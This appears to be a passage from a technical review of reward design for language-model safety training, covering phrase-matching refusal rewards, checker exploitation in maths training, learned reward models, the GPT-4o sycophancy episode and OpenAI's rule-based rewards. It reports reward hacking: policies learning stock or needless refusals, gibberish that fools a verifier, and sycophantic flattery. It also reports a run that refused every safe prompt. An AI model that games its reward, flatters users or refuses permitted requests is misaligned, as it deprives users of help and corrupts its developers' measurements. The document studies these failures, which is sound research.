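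When a rule for measuring safety is also used as a reward, its mistakes become incentives for the policy. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) gives error rates for a phrase matcher on 100 responses labelled by three experts. These rates correspond to 33 mistakes among 62 failed attacks and 5 among 38 successful ones. Used as a reward on risky prompts, the matcher would have penalised over half of the harmless responses and given the highest reward to about one in eight of the harmful ones. A policy in training would produce a different mix of responses, and training would shift that mix towards those the matcher overrates.

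### Training on refusal phrases

Yao and colleagues measured how training on such rewards changes a model. They used the 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, an open model that takes images and text. They first fine-tuned each model on 2,439 example answers, nine tenths of them to harmless questions, so that it started out willing to help. They then trained it with GRPO on one of three rewards (R1, R2 or R3), all of which used the same eleven-phrase refusal detector.

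R1, the phrase-matching reward described earlier, ignores the image and the content of the answer. Some training runs also included ambiguous prompts, on which R1 gave 2.0 for refusing and 0.5 for answering.

R2 adds a comparison with a reference answer written in advance by a much larger model. If c is the share of the reference's words that appear in the response, the reward is

R2 = 0.5 · b + 3 · √c + adjustments

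where b is a revised score for refusing or answering. On risky prompts, b is +2.0 for a refusal and −2.5 for anything else. On harmless prompts, a refusal gets −1.5 and an answer +1.0. On ambiguous ones, a refusal now gets −0.2 and an answer +0.5. Word order doesn't matter, and extra words cost only the usual 0.01 each.

R3 keeps all of this and adds a check on whether the response uses the image. Before training, a large model listed the objects, people and actions in each picture, about 19 per image. R3 gives points for mentioning them and deducts points for content words found in neither the list nor the reference answer. This check also only matches words, so a response can earn points by naming objects without saying anything true about them.

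Qwen3-VL-235B, which was not used in these training runs, judged the trained models' responses. It was given the image, the question, the risk label and the reference answer. It classified a response as reward hacking if the response ignored the question, refused needlessly, collapsed into a stock refusal, was too cautious to be useful, or sacrificed the task to look safe. A correct refusal of a risky request did not count. The table gives the percentage of responses classified as hacking on a test set of 239 harmless and 81 risky prompts.

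| Training reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: refusal phrases | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| R2: adds overlap with a reference answer | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| R3: adds mentions of objects in the image | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

The R1 figures may seem surprising, because refusing a harmless prompt costs the policy 3 points. But answering a risky one costs it 6. If the policy thinks a prompt has probability p of being risky, refusing has the higher expected reward when

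6p > 3(1 − p)

or p > 1/3. A policy that is two thirds sure a question is harmless therefore does no worse by refusing it. Larger models can tell the two kinds of prompt apart more often, which may be one reason why they hacked less.

R2's new points for refusing and answering move this threshold only to about 36 per cent, so they probably don't explain its improvement on clear-cut prompts. The reference answer is a more likely explanation. A refusal shares few words with a helpful answer, so refusing a harmless question now loses most of the overlap score. The rule is still crude, but the reference answer adds information from a far more capable model about what each question needs.

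The judge also compared each trained model's response with the fine-tuned model's response to the same prompt, scoring both from 0 to 10. Under R1, the average score fell by 0.98 points for the smallest model and 0.64 for the largest, even though the smallest model's training reward kept rising. At 32 billion parameters, 54.9 per cent of responses were worse than before training. Under R2, the average rose by 0.01 to 0.48 points across all model sizes, but at least a quarter of responses still got worse.

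Yao and colleagues asked whether training creates failures or leaves old ones in place. In four settings (R1 and R2, each at the smallest and largest sizes), hacking was more common among cases where the trained model's response earned more reward than the fine-tuned model's than it was overall. The reward was therefore favouring responses that the judge rejected. Some of these failures may not be new, because the measure does not check whether the fine-tuned model's response was acceptable. The fall in paired scores under R1 is firmer evidence that training did harm.

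Yao and colleagues conclude that R3's keyword check on images was harmful, because hacking was more common under R3 than under R2 at every model size. That is hard to establish with this test set, because the gaps of 2.2 to 3.4 points are only 7 to 11 responses out of 320, and any single one could be chance. Including ambiguous prompts widens the gap for the smallest model to about 31 responses out of 512, which is more persuasive.

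In another test, on questions about charts, they replaced the keyword check with a model that judged whether the response matched the image. Hacking fell from 10.0 to 8.5 per cent. They attribute the drop to the more reliable check, but the task had also changed. The same model also judged responses in both training and the final evaluation, so the policy may have learned what that judge scores highly.

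A harsher experiment used a reward that did not depend on whether the prompt was risky. The exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request" scored +5.0, any other response containing "sorry" or "cannot" scored +1.0, and everything else scored −1.0. Responses over 15 words lost points for length. The policy that maximises this reward gives the +5.0 sentence in response to every prompt. Even that policy would have a hacking rate below 100 per cent, because correctly refusing a risky prompt doesn't count as hacking.

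Yao and colleagues trained on this reward with three algorithms. Under GRPO, 48 to 53 per cent of responses were reward hacks, depending on model size. Under RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others in its group, the figure was 67 to 68 per cent. Under DAPO, a modified form of GRPO, it was 67.2 per cent for the smallest model and 45.5 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter model.

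They suggest that GRPO held up better than RLOO because its normalisation shrinks extreme rewards. If one of eight answers contains the stock sentence and scores +5.0 while the others score −1.0, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of +2.65, and RLOO in its standard form gives it +6. The smaller advantage slows the move towards the stock sentence, but the answer containing it still scores highest.

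These results cover one family of models, and the judge was not checked against human labels. The judge's definition of hacking deals mainly with empty caution. None of its criteria mentions a response that opens with an apology and then supplies the harmful content, so the hacking rates don't show how often models learned to do that.

### Rules and model-based checkers in mathematics

Research on mathematics shows how well hand-written rules can do when a correct answer is available. Huang and colleagues tested three widely used rule-based verifiers, which are programs that compare a model's final answer with the known one. They ran the verifiers on answers to 4,000 problems from four training sets and checked the verdicts against GPT-4o's labels, which agreed closely with people's.

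About 99 per cent of the answers the programs accepted were correct. But the programs rejected 14 per cent of correct answers on average, usually because they were written in an unexpected form. In one example, a model gave an angle as 45° and the program rejected it because the answer key had π/4. Stronger models had more of their correct answers rejected, and on a set of general science questions one leading program accepted only 47 per cent of correct answers.

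Huang and colleagues then asked a small language model to recheck each answer the rules had rejected. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO and no KL penalty. The policy averaged 55.0 per cent on six maths benchmarks when trained with the rules alone, and 57.3 per cent when trained with the recheck as well.

Fine-tuning the small model to be a better checker backfired. Among answers that the rules had rejected, it now recognised 62 per cent of the correct ones, up from 49, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But after about 450 training iterations, its rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell, because the policy had learned to output a single meaningless symbol or a long run of gibberish, which the checker accepted. The policy's benchmark score peaked at 55.6 per cent and then collapsed. On science questions, training with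 this checker left the policy at 35.9 per cent, slightly below where it had started, while training with rules alone raised it to 41.4.

Accuracy on a fixed set of answers was therefore a poor predictor of how well the checker would work as a reward. A training run without problems doesn't prove that a checker is robust either. Before fine-tuning, the small model already accepted meaningless symbols in 23.6 per cent of tests, but the policy never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to find the flaw.

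The type of checker also mattered. The one that failed wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, while another model, trained to output only the verdict, stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such studies, reports that model-based verifiers tend to accept too much. In one study it covers, trivial strings led Llama-3-70B to accept wrong answers about 81 per cent of the time and GPT-4o about 15 per cent. Both models date from 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

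### Safety has no answer key

The maths programs are precise because they compare an answer with a known solution, whereas a phrase list has no such reference. The programs mostly err by rejecting correct answers, but a phrase list also accepts harmful responses.

Wrongly rejecting a good answer has different consequences in mathematics and in safety. A policy that loses reward for writing 45° can learn to write the equivalent π/4, but one that loses reward for safe advice can learn to refuse, which is less useful. If safety follows the pattern in mathematics, these wrongful rejections could become more common as models improve, because a more capable model can find more ways to be safe and helpful without using a phrase on the list.

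For the same reason, the two-stage check doesn't transfer directly to safety. It works in mathematics because an answer that passes the rules is almost certainly right and needs no second check. A phrase list used as the first stage would accept any harmful response that contained an apology. Checking every response with a model avoids this, but the policy can exploit that model's mistakes.

R2's reference answers are the closest thing to an answer key in these safety experiments. A person or a larger model has to write a good response to every training prompt, and scoring by word overlap still misses different responses that are equally good.

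Some safety requirements are easier for a program to check, especially for agents, which are models that act by calling software tools. In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained agents to refuse malicious requests without calling any tool. Their program checked for the markers that normally enclose a tool call and withheld the reward if it found any. The agents then tried to call tools without the markers, so Sha and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise refusals and required agents to pass both checks.

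Training on the combined reward raised a 7-billion-parameter agent's score on the researchers' own test of malicious requests from 0.9 to 99.2 per cent. The researchers did not report a score for the program alone, so the classifier's share of the gain is unclear. The same training lowered the agent's accuracy on a public test of ordinary tool use from 95.3 to 84.3 per cent, and a 14-billion-parameter agent's accuracy fell from 95.5 to 68.5 per cent.

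### Does gaming one check spread to other behaviour?

A model that learns to satisfy a poor check might only do one task badly, or it might become less trustworthy in general. Training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can lead to bad behaviour in unrelated settings, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) links this to reward hacking, claiming in its subtitle that "Hacking harmless tasks generalizes to misaligned behavior". In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* connected the same effect with the kind of reinforcement learning that developers use on real products.

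Misalignment of this sort may also be hard to detect after an attempt to remove it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common countermeasures can hide it behind contextual triggers, so a model could pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when a prompt contains a trigger.

The multimodal experiments do not show whether a phrase-matching safety reward has such wider effects. Yao and colleagues drew their safety test prompts from the same four benchmarks as their training prompts, so they tested safety only on familiar kinds of question.

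## What does a reward model learned from preferences teach a model?

Whether an answer does harm depends on what it means and who is asking. A table of lethal painkiller doses may belong in a nursing course, but giving it to someone who has just written that they want to die could lead to their death. No list of phrases can separate the two cases, because the answers may be identical. A learned reward model scores the answer together with the prompt, and its training labels can capture distinctions that people recognise but struggle to write as rules.

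### Rules for mathematics, a learned model for safety

The Chinese company DeepSeek used both kinds of scorer to train DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. On mathematics, programming and logic problems, programs compared the policy's final answer with a known one or ran its code against tests. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeek-R1* that they avoided learned reward models on these tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training, and because retraining the reward model would take more computing power and complicate the process.

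An answer's safety can't be checked against a known correct answer, so DeepSeek trained a model to score it. The company collected 106,000 prompts with model-written answers, labelled the answers safe or unsafe under written guidelines, and trained the reward model to tell the two groups apart. The model learned from single answers rather than the pairs that the Bradley–Terry method needs, so its score can mean "unsafe" without reference to a second answer, much as a safety classifier's can. A supplement to the paper describes the training data as ranked answers, which doesn't match this account.

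DeepSeek's separate reward model for helpfulness did learn from preference pairs, using 66,000 of them. An earlier language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged which answer in each pair was better four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner.

DeepSeek used its learned helpfulness and safety scores only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of reinforcement learning, because its researchers had found that longer training on such scores could lead to reward hacking. In their example, the helpfulness score kept rising while the policy got worse at competitive programming. This example doesn't show how soon the safety model would have failed.

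The short run probably restrained the policy more than the KL penalty did. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a KL weight of 0.001 for the first stage of reinforcement learning, and the last stage kept most of the same settings. At that weight, the penalty for making an answer a hundred times as likely is less than 0.005 of a point.

In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 was about as safe as the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, a level the company calls moderate. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study, found that R1 answered a substantial share of unsafe prompts harmfully, and found some evidence that it was much less safe than DeepSeek-V3. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the safety reward model, since training for reasoning also changed the policy.

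### How errors get into the scores

Errors can begin with the instructions to annotators. Suppose a user asks how to forge a signature, and annotators must choose between a refusal and a working method. If their instructions say only "choose the better answer", some will choose the method because it is more useful. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60:40 split in favour of the refusal gives it a reward 0.4 points higher than the method's. Clearer instructions might produce a 95:5 split and a difference of 2.9 points.

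Training then magnifies the difference. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the odds of one answer over another by their preference odds raised to the power 1/β. At β = 0.25, the 60:40 split multiplies the odds of refusing rather than giving the method by about 5, and the 95:5 split multiplies them by about 130,000.

Preference comparisons can also leave some of a reward model's rankings undetermined. Suppose annotators compare refusals only with other refusals, and harmful answers only with other harmful answers. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding ten points to every harmful answer's score would fit the labels equally well. Whether a refusal scores above a harmful answer then depends on how the network generalises, not on the labels alone.

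Gaps in real data are less extreme, but the choice of data still matters. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on two public collections of preferences. One was particularly helpful for judging safety, while the other was better for factual accuracy. Combining them gave a better average score than using either alone, whichever language model the reward model was built on.

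Other errors arise when a reward model learns features that merely accompany good answers. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) call this reward misgeneralisation in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. A feature such as length predicts the labels in the training data without reflecting what people want, so a reward model that relies on it scores the policy's new answers unreliably during training. The paper lists overly cautious answers among the possible results.

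An apology could mislead a reward model in the same way. Suppose that in every training pair the better answer is both harmless and apologetic, the worse one is neither, and annotators choose the better one 95 per cent of the time. The data then determine only the combined value of the two features, which is 2.9 points. A simple additive model that starts with no preference between them will learn to give each about 1.5 points, so it will score an apology followed by harmful instructions as highly as safe advice with no apology.

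Direct comparisons between those two kinds of answer would fix the problem, but more of the existing labels would not. DeepSeek took a similar precaution against length bias by making sure the preferred and rejected answers in its helpfulness data had comparable lengths overall. Developers can balance the data this way only for features they have thought of.

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes an early case of over-training on a learned safety score. A language model used written principles to compare answers for harmlessness, and a reward model learned from those comparisons. Policies trained on this reward model for too long could become overly harsh towards people who made harmful requests, or add boilerplate reassurance to most of their replies. A good reply to a harmful request may well object to it or comfort the person, so the policies may have been exaggerating features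 that had earned high scores when used in moderation.

Even a reward model that ranks its training pairs correctly may be poorly calibrated, meaning that its scores don't predict how often people would choose each answer. A three-point lead should correspond to 95 choices in 100. Fitting the model minimises a loss of

log(1 + exp(−Δ))

for each pair, where Δ is the preferred answer's lead. The loss is 0.049 for a lead of three points and 0.002 for a lead of six, so when all the labels agree, the data barely distinguish between the two. The trained policy may differ enormously, because at β = 0.25 the extra three points multiply the preferred answer's odds by about 160,000.

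The data constrain scores even less for answers that are better or stranger than any in the training set. The reward model might score a better answer no higher and a strange one far too high, as in extremal Goodhart. Miao and colleagues found signs that hacked answers are strange in this sense. In experiments with four language models and 15 datasets, they looked at the internal representation of a reward model the team had designed. Answers that GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking lay far from those the policy gave before reinforcement learning.

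Arbitrary preferences between equally good answers cause a milder problem. One part of *RewardBench 2* uses questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers. A reward model does well if it scores all the correct answers above the wrong ones, with a gap between the two groups wider than the spread among the correct ones. The leading models scored between 67 and 91 per cent. In safety training, a reward model that arbitrarily prefers one of several equally good refusals could teach the policy to use that wording everywhere.

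### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers usually combine several reward signals, and adding one can change which answers get the highest total reward. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

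OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an "early assessment" of the cause. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

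The company did not give the weights, but invented numbers can illustrate how such a shift can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and an agreeable one 0.6, while a signal trained on user ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. Once the user-rating signal carries more than a third of the total weight, the higher combined score switches from the frank answer to the agreeable one, even though neither signal's scores have changed.

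Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. The company judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had gone into the reward, so a policy that had learned to win approval would probably do well on both the reward and the trial. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. Several things changed at once, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the new reward.

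### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the same order as a trusted set of labels. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the speed of training also depends on the distances between them. The researchers measure these distances by reward variance, the variance of the scores across the policy's answers to a prompt.

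Imagine a policy that gives a safe and a harmful answer equally often. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.50. Both are perfectly accurate, but the variance is 0.25 for the first and 0.000025 for the second. Without a KL penalty or any rescaling, a basic policy-gradient method takes 100 times as long to make the same change under the second model. For language models in general, Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

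(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 thus raises this minimum tenfold.

Multiplying the second model's scores by 100 would solve the problem in this example. Razin and colleagues therefore put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. A reward model then has low variance if it gives similar scores to the policy's common answers and uses most of its range on answers that the policy rarely gives. A different policy might give more of the answers that the reward model separates well, so the same reward model can work well for one policy and badly for another.

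To test the theory, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several reward models. A high-quality public reward model served as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on its labels for different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They built a sixth by compressing the gold reward's scores while keeping their order, and they also trained the policy directly on the gold reward. The table leaves out two of the mixtures.

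| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers (%) | Accuracy on the dataset's answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Learned from an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Learned from the dataset's answers only | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

The compressed gold reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on one learned model raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward itself. After one pass, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

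These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about accuracy in general. The experiment also used RLOO rather than GRPO. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would spread bunched scores apart again and might reduce the disadvantage of low variance.

Training on a learned reward model started fast, but when it continued for long enough, the gold reward levelled off sooner than under direct training and could fall. Policies trained on more accurate reward models typically reached a given gold reward at a smaller KL distance from the starting policy. Training on less accurate ones was fast partly because it moved the policy further, which makes rare, overrated answers a greater risk.

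The table also shows that a reward model's accuracy depends on which answers it is tested on. The model that learned only from the dataset had the highest accuracy of the five on the dataset's answers and the lowest on the policy's, even though training had not yet changed the policy. Part of that gap may arise because answers from a single policy are harder to rank, since even the model that learned only from such answers got 66 per cent right. Still, Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on the dataset and low accuracy on the policy's answers tended to cause reward hacking. Iterated RLHF is meant to close the gap between the two accuracies.

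A reward model with high variance still needs to be accurate. In a second experiment, the researchers trained several policies against four public reward models. One had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the gold reward did not rise to match. The most accurate model was not always the best choice either.

Accuracy is a better guide for best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers on tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and following instructions. The reward models' average accuracy on *RewardBench 2* correlated with the results at 0.87.

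The link between benchmark scores and policy quality was weaker when Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO. Across 17 reward models, low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results. But among reward models that suited the policy and the training prompts, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality, averaging about 60 on nine tests, compared with 54.1 before training. Some reward models with higher scores often failed to improve the policy because they had been built from a different language model than the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that good accuracy is necessary for strong results but does not guarantee them, and they advise developers to copy the recipe of a top-ranked reward model instead of using the model itself.

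Other evidence suggests that better reward models help. Gao and colleagues, for example, got longer-lasting gains from larger ones. Benchmark rankings are less reliable among the best reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, in this group, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training.

None of these experiments tests whether a more accurate safety scorer produces a safer policy. In the safety part of *RewardBench 2*, each item has one answer that declines the request and three that comply, and the reward model has to rank the refusal highest. The leading models did so on 88 to 97 per cent of items. A reward model that preferred refusals on every prompt would also do well, so a high score does not rule out over-refusal.

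## Do written rules graded by a language model do better than human-labelled preferences?

Written rules applied by a language model are easier to correct than a learned reward model. But the approach overlaps with human labelling, since annotators who compare answers for safety usually follow written instructions too. The two differ in whether a language model or a person applies the instructions to each answer, and in whether the policy is trained on those judgements directly or through a reward model learned from them.

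### From human raters to a model grader

At first, people judged whether a chatbot had followed written rules. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot trained to follow 23 short rules, such as not offering financial advice. A rater saw one rule, tried to talk the chatbot into breaking it, and then reported whether it had. The researchers used these reports to train a reward model that estimates the probability that the chatbot broke a given rule in a given conversation. Sparrow's reward combined the average score across the rules with the score from a second reward model, trained on human preferences between responses.

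Raters agreed more when they judged dialogues against specific harm rules than when they judged the same dialogues against one general rule forbidding harmful statements. Agreement was 0.53 on whether a dialogue broke any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it broke the general one, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Specific rules also helped the reward model. A model given each rule alongside the dialogue correctly ranked pairs in which one dialogue broke a rule and the other didn't 85 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a general safety classifier trained on the same labels.

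However, when raters looked for harm of any kind, at least 19 of 566 dialogues contained a harm that no specific rule covered. Raters who tried to make the finished chatbot break a rule succeeded 8 per cent of the time, but training did little to reduce violations of the rules on stereotypes, insults, and medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suspect that they had collected too little data on these rules. They add that many of the people who supplied the ordinary preferences had never worked with the rules and may have chosen answers that broke them.

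Sparrow needed more than 14,000 conversations annotated by people. For GPT-4 (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023), OpenAI used a language model as the grader. GPT-4 itself sorted each answer into one of four classes using a written rubric, and its classifications determined an extra reward during PPO on some prompts. OpenAI has used rule-based rewards in its safety training since GPT-4's launch, but it did not publish a full description or a comparison with human labels until 2024.

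### How OpenAI's rule-based rewards work

Mu and colleagues began with a policy covering erotic material, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The policy assigns every request one of three response types. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't comply. A soft refusal, for people at risk of self-harm, also acknowledges how the person feels. The model should answer all other requests, including some that look dangerous, such as classifying a hateful text.

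The researchers then wrote 21 true-or-false statements, which they call propositions, for the grader to judge. For each one, they gave the grader a description and a few worked examples and told it to output only "yes" or "no". They used the probabilities of those two words to estimate whether the proposition was true. The grader was a model fine-tuned only to be helpful, which they chose because it was more precise at labelling disallowed content.

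Ranking rules state which combinations of propositions are better than others. For a hard refusal, an apology with no judgemental language ranks first, a refusal that lectures the user ranks lower, and an answer with disallowed content ranks last. The rules sort answers into five classes, from "ideal" to "disallowed". The probability of each class is the product of the probabilities of the relevant propositions, rescaled so that the five results add up to one. The class and proposition probabilities are both used as features, giving 20 features for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for requests the model should answer.

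The total reward for an answer is

R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where R_helpful comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness preferences, each φ is a feature and each w is its weight. Addition is only one way to combine a safety score with a helpfulness score.

To choose the weights, Mu and colleagues needed answers of known quality. They took about 6,700 prompts and had a language model write four answers to each. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, it might write one ideal refusal, two refusals with faults and one answer containing the disallowed content. If answer a should rank above answer b, the loss for that pair is

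max(0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a))

This hinge loss falls to zero once the better answer scores one point higher than the worse one, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The hinge loss therefore suits OpenAI's aim of having the rules enforce the safety ranking without outweighing the helpfulness score. Because there are so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per response type would have been enough.

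The method needed human labels at only one stage. The researchers marked which propositions were true of each of 518 completions, then revised the grader's instructions by hand until its labels mostly matched theirs.

The following invented example shows the scoring for a request that calls for a hard refusal. It uses three features, with weights of +1 for "refuses", −1.5 for "judgemental" and −2 for "disallowed content".

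| Answer | Helpfulness score | Refuses | Judgemental | Disallowed | Reward from rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short apology and refusal | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 1.04 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.02 | −0.44 | −0.14 |
| Harmful instructions | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.97 | −1.97 | −0.97 |

The helpfulness score alone would rank the harmful instructions first, but the total score ranks the answers correctly. The short refusal scores 1.18 points above the lecture, so that pair adds nothing to the loss. The lecture scores only 0.83 points above the instructions, which leaves a loss of about 0.17. Changing the weight on disallowed content from −2 to −2.2 would widen that gap to just over one point and remove the loss.

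A response that apologises and then gives harmful instructions can get past a phrase matcher. If the grader detected the instructions, though, the heavy penalty for disallowed content would outweigh the credit for refusing.

### Safer or better balanced?

Mu and colleagues compared three models about the size of GPT-4, all trained with PPO. The first learned only from helpfulness data. For the second, annotators rated four completions per safety prompt from 1 to 7 and supplied an ideal answer. They followed detailed instructions and had spent months on similar prompts. The third used the rules instead of those ratings. Members of the research team judged the answers without knowing which model wrote each one. They considered 283 of the test prompts safe to answer and 70 to require a hard refusal.

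| Safety training | Answers that were not unsafe (%) | Safe prompts not refused (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness data only) | 93.64 | 98.13 | 95.8 |
| Human labels | 100.00 | 84.70 | 91.7 |
| LLM-graded rules | 97.27 | 97.01 | 97.1 |

Training on human labels produced a safer model than training on rules did, but with a worse balance between the two percentages. The paper bases its headline claim on the F1 score, the harmonic mean of those percentages, which weights them equally. By that measure, the model trained on human safety labels did worse than the one with no safety training.

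Compared with human labels, the rules led to 2.7 percentage points more unsafe answers and 12.3 points fewer needless refusals. Taking those percentages at face value, the human-labelled model is better for anyone who thinks an unsafe answer is more than about 4.5 times as bad as a needless refusal. The rates in real use would also depend on how many users make dangerous requests.

A larger automated test supports the same ordering on safety. It used 790 prompts that OpenAI's moderation model had flagged as unsafe, taken from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The table gives the percentage of answers that each of three automated judges classified as not unsafe.

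| Judge | Helpfulness only | Human labels | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule grader | 69.34 | 99.82 | 96.03 |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 73.70 | 98.99 | 95.90 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 85.67 | 98.76 | 95.19 |

The rule-trained model gave unsafe answers about four times as often as the model trained on human-labelled preferences, according to Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta that was not used in the training. The gap was even larger when measured with the rule grader, which had supplied the rule-trained model's reward, so evaluator bias in its favour does not explain the safety lead of the model trained on human-labelled preferences.

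Over-refusal depended heavily on the prompts. The model trained on human labels refused 4.5 per cent of 198 safe prompts from XSTest, and the rule-trained model refused 0.5 per cent. In the human evaluation, which included the same XSTest prompts, the model trained on human labels refused 15.3 per cent of the safe prompts. Most of those refusals must therefore have been on WildChat prompts that the moderation model had flagged but the evaluators thought safe. These prompts are closer to the boundary between safe and unsafe than XSTest questions such as how to kill a Python process.

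### The run that refused everything

In these comparisons, the model trained on human labels was a second attempt. The first refused every safe prompt in the test set, and refusing so readily also gave it a perfect safety score.

Mu and colleagues traced the failure to the reward model's training data. They had asked annotators for varied completions but had not specified how many safe prompts should include a refusal as a bad example. Only a third did, so there were three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. Safety data made up just 1 per cent of the training set, but the imbalance was enough to make the reward model score refusals of safe prompts almost as highly as helpful answers. The researchers then replaced one of the weaker completions for every safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50, and trained again.

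Part of this was an ordinary mistake in collecting data, which it would be unfair to blame on learned reward models in general. Rules don't remove the risk either, because the fitted weights might not have penalised refusals if the synthetic answers to safe prompts had contained none. But the researchers chose which four kinds of answer to generate for each prompt, so they could make sure to include a refusal.

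The spread of the error and its late discovery do count against learned reward models. A shortage within 1 per cent of the data changed the policy's behaviour on every safe test prompt, and the team found out only after a full PPO run. They could have found the problem without any policy training by comparing the average rewards for refusals and helpful answers on safe prompts. Mu and colleagues published this comparison, and it shows the problem. The rules directly lower the reward whenever the policy refuses a safe prompt, provided that the system has classified the prompt as safe.

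The repaired data may still have favoured refusals. The study did not vary the share of bad refusals any further, so it can't show how many of the remaining needless refusals come from learning a reward model and how many from this dataset.

### How much of the difference comes from the rules?

The two models also had different fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The rule-trained model trained on the synthetic ideal answers, while the human-labelled model trained on ones that annotators had written or chosen. Experiments with a smaller policy help separate the effect of this difference from the effect of the reward. The published table seems to have its two column headings swapped in most rows, so the figures below follow the description in the paper's text.

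| Training of the smaller policy | Not unsafe (%) | Safe prompts not refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 84.9 | 95.6 |
| Human labels | 99.3 | 75.3 |
| Synthetic fine-tuning, no reward from rules | 89.2 | 95.6 |
| Reward from rules, no synthetic fine-tuning | 95.8 | 88.8 |
| Both | 94.5 | 93.7 |
| Both, with hand-set weights | 96.2 | 90.3 |
| Both, with hand-set weights times ten | 98.6 | 87.7 |

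Most of the safety gain came from the reward, since the policy trained with the reward but without synthetic fine-tuning was about as safe as the policy trained with both. But it refused 11.2 per cent of safe prompts, compared with 6.3 per cent for the policy trained with both, so the fine-tuning data contributed to the better balance between safety and over-refusal.

For the last two rows, Mu and colleagues tested the value of fitting the weights by setting them by hand instead. They gave an ideal answer +1, an acceptable one with poor style +1/3, an unacceptable or illogical one −1/3 and a disallowed one −1, then tried the same numbers multiplied by ten. Hand-set weights made the policy safer than fitted ones did, but also led to more needless refusals. Fitting therefore improved the balance between safety and needless refusals, although simple weights also worked.

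With the weights multiplied by ten, the policy was nearly as safe as the human-labelled one and refused 12.3 per cent of safe prompts, compared with 24.7 per cent. This is stronger evidence for the rules than the F1 comparison, because it hardly depends on how one weighs harm against refusal. However, an automated judge produced these figures using the same propositions as the reward, and nobody repeated the human evaluation for this run.

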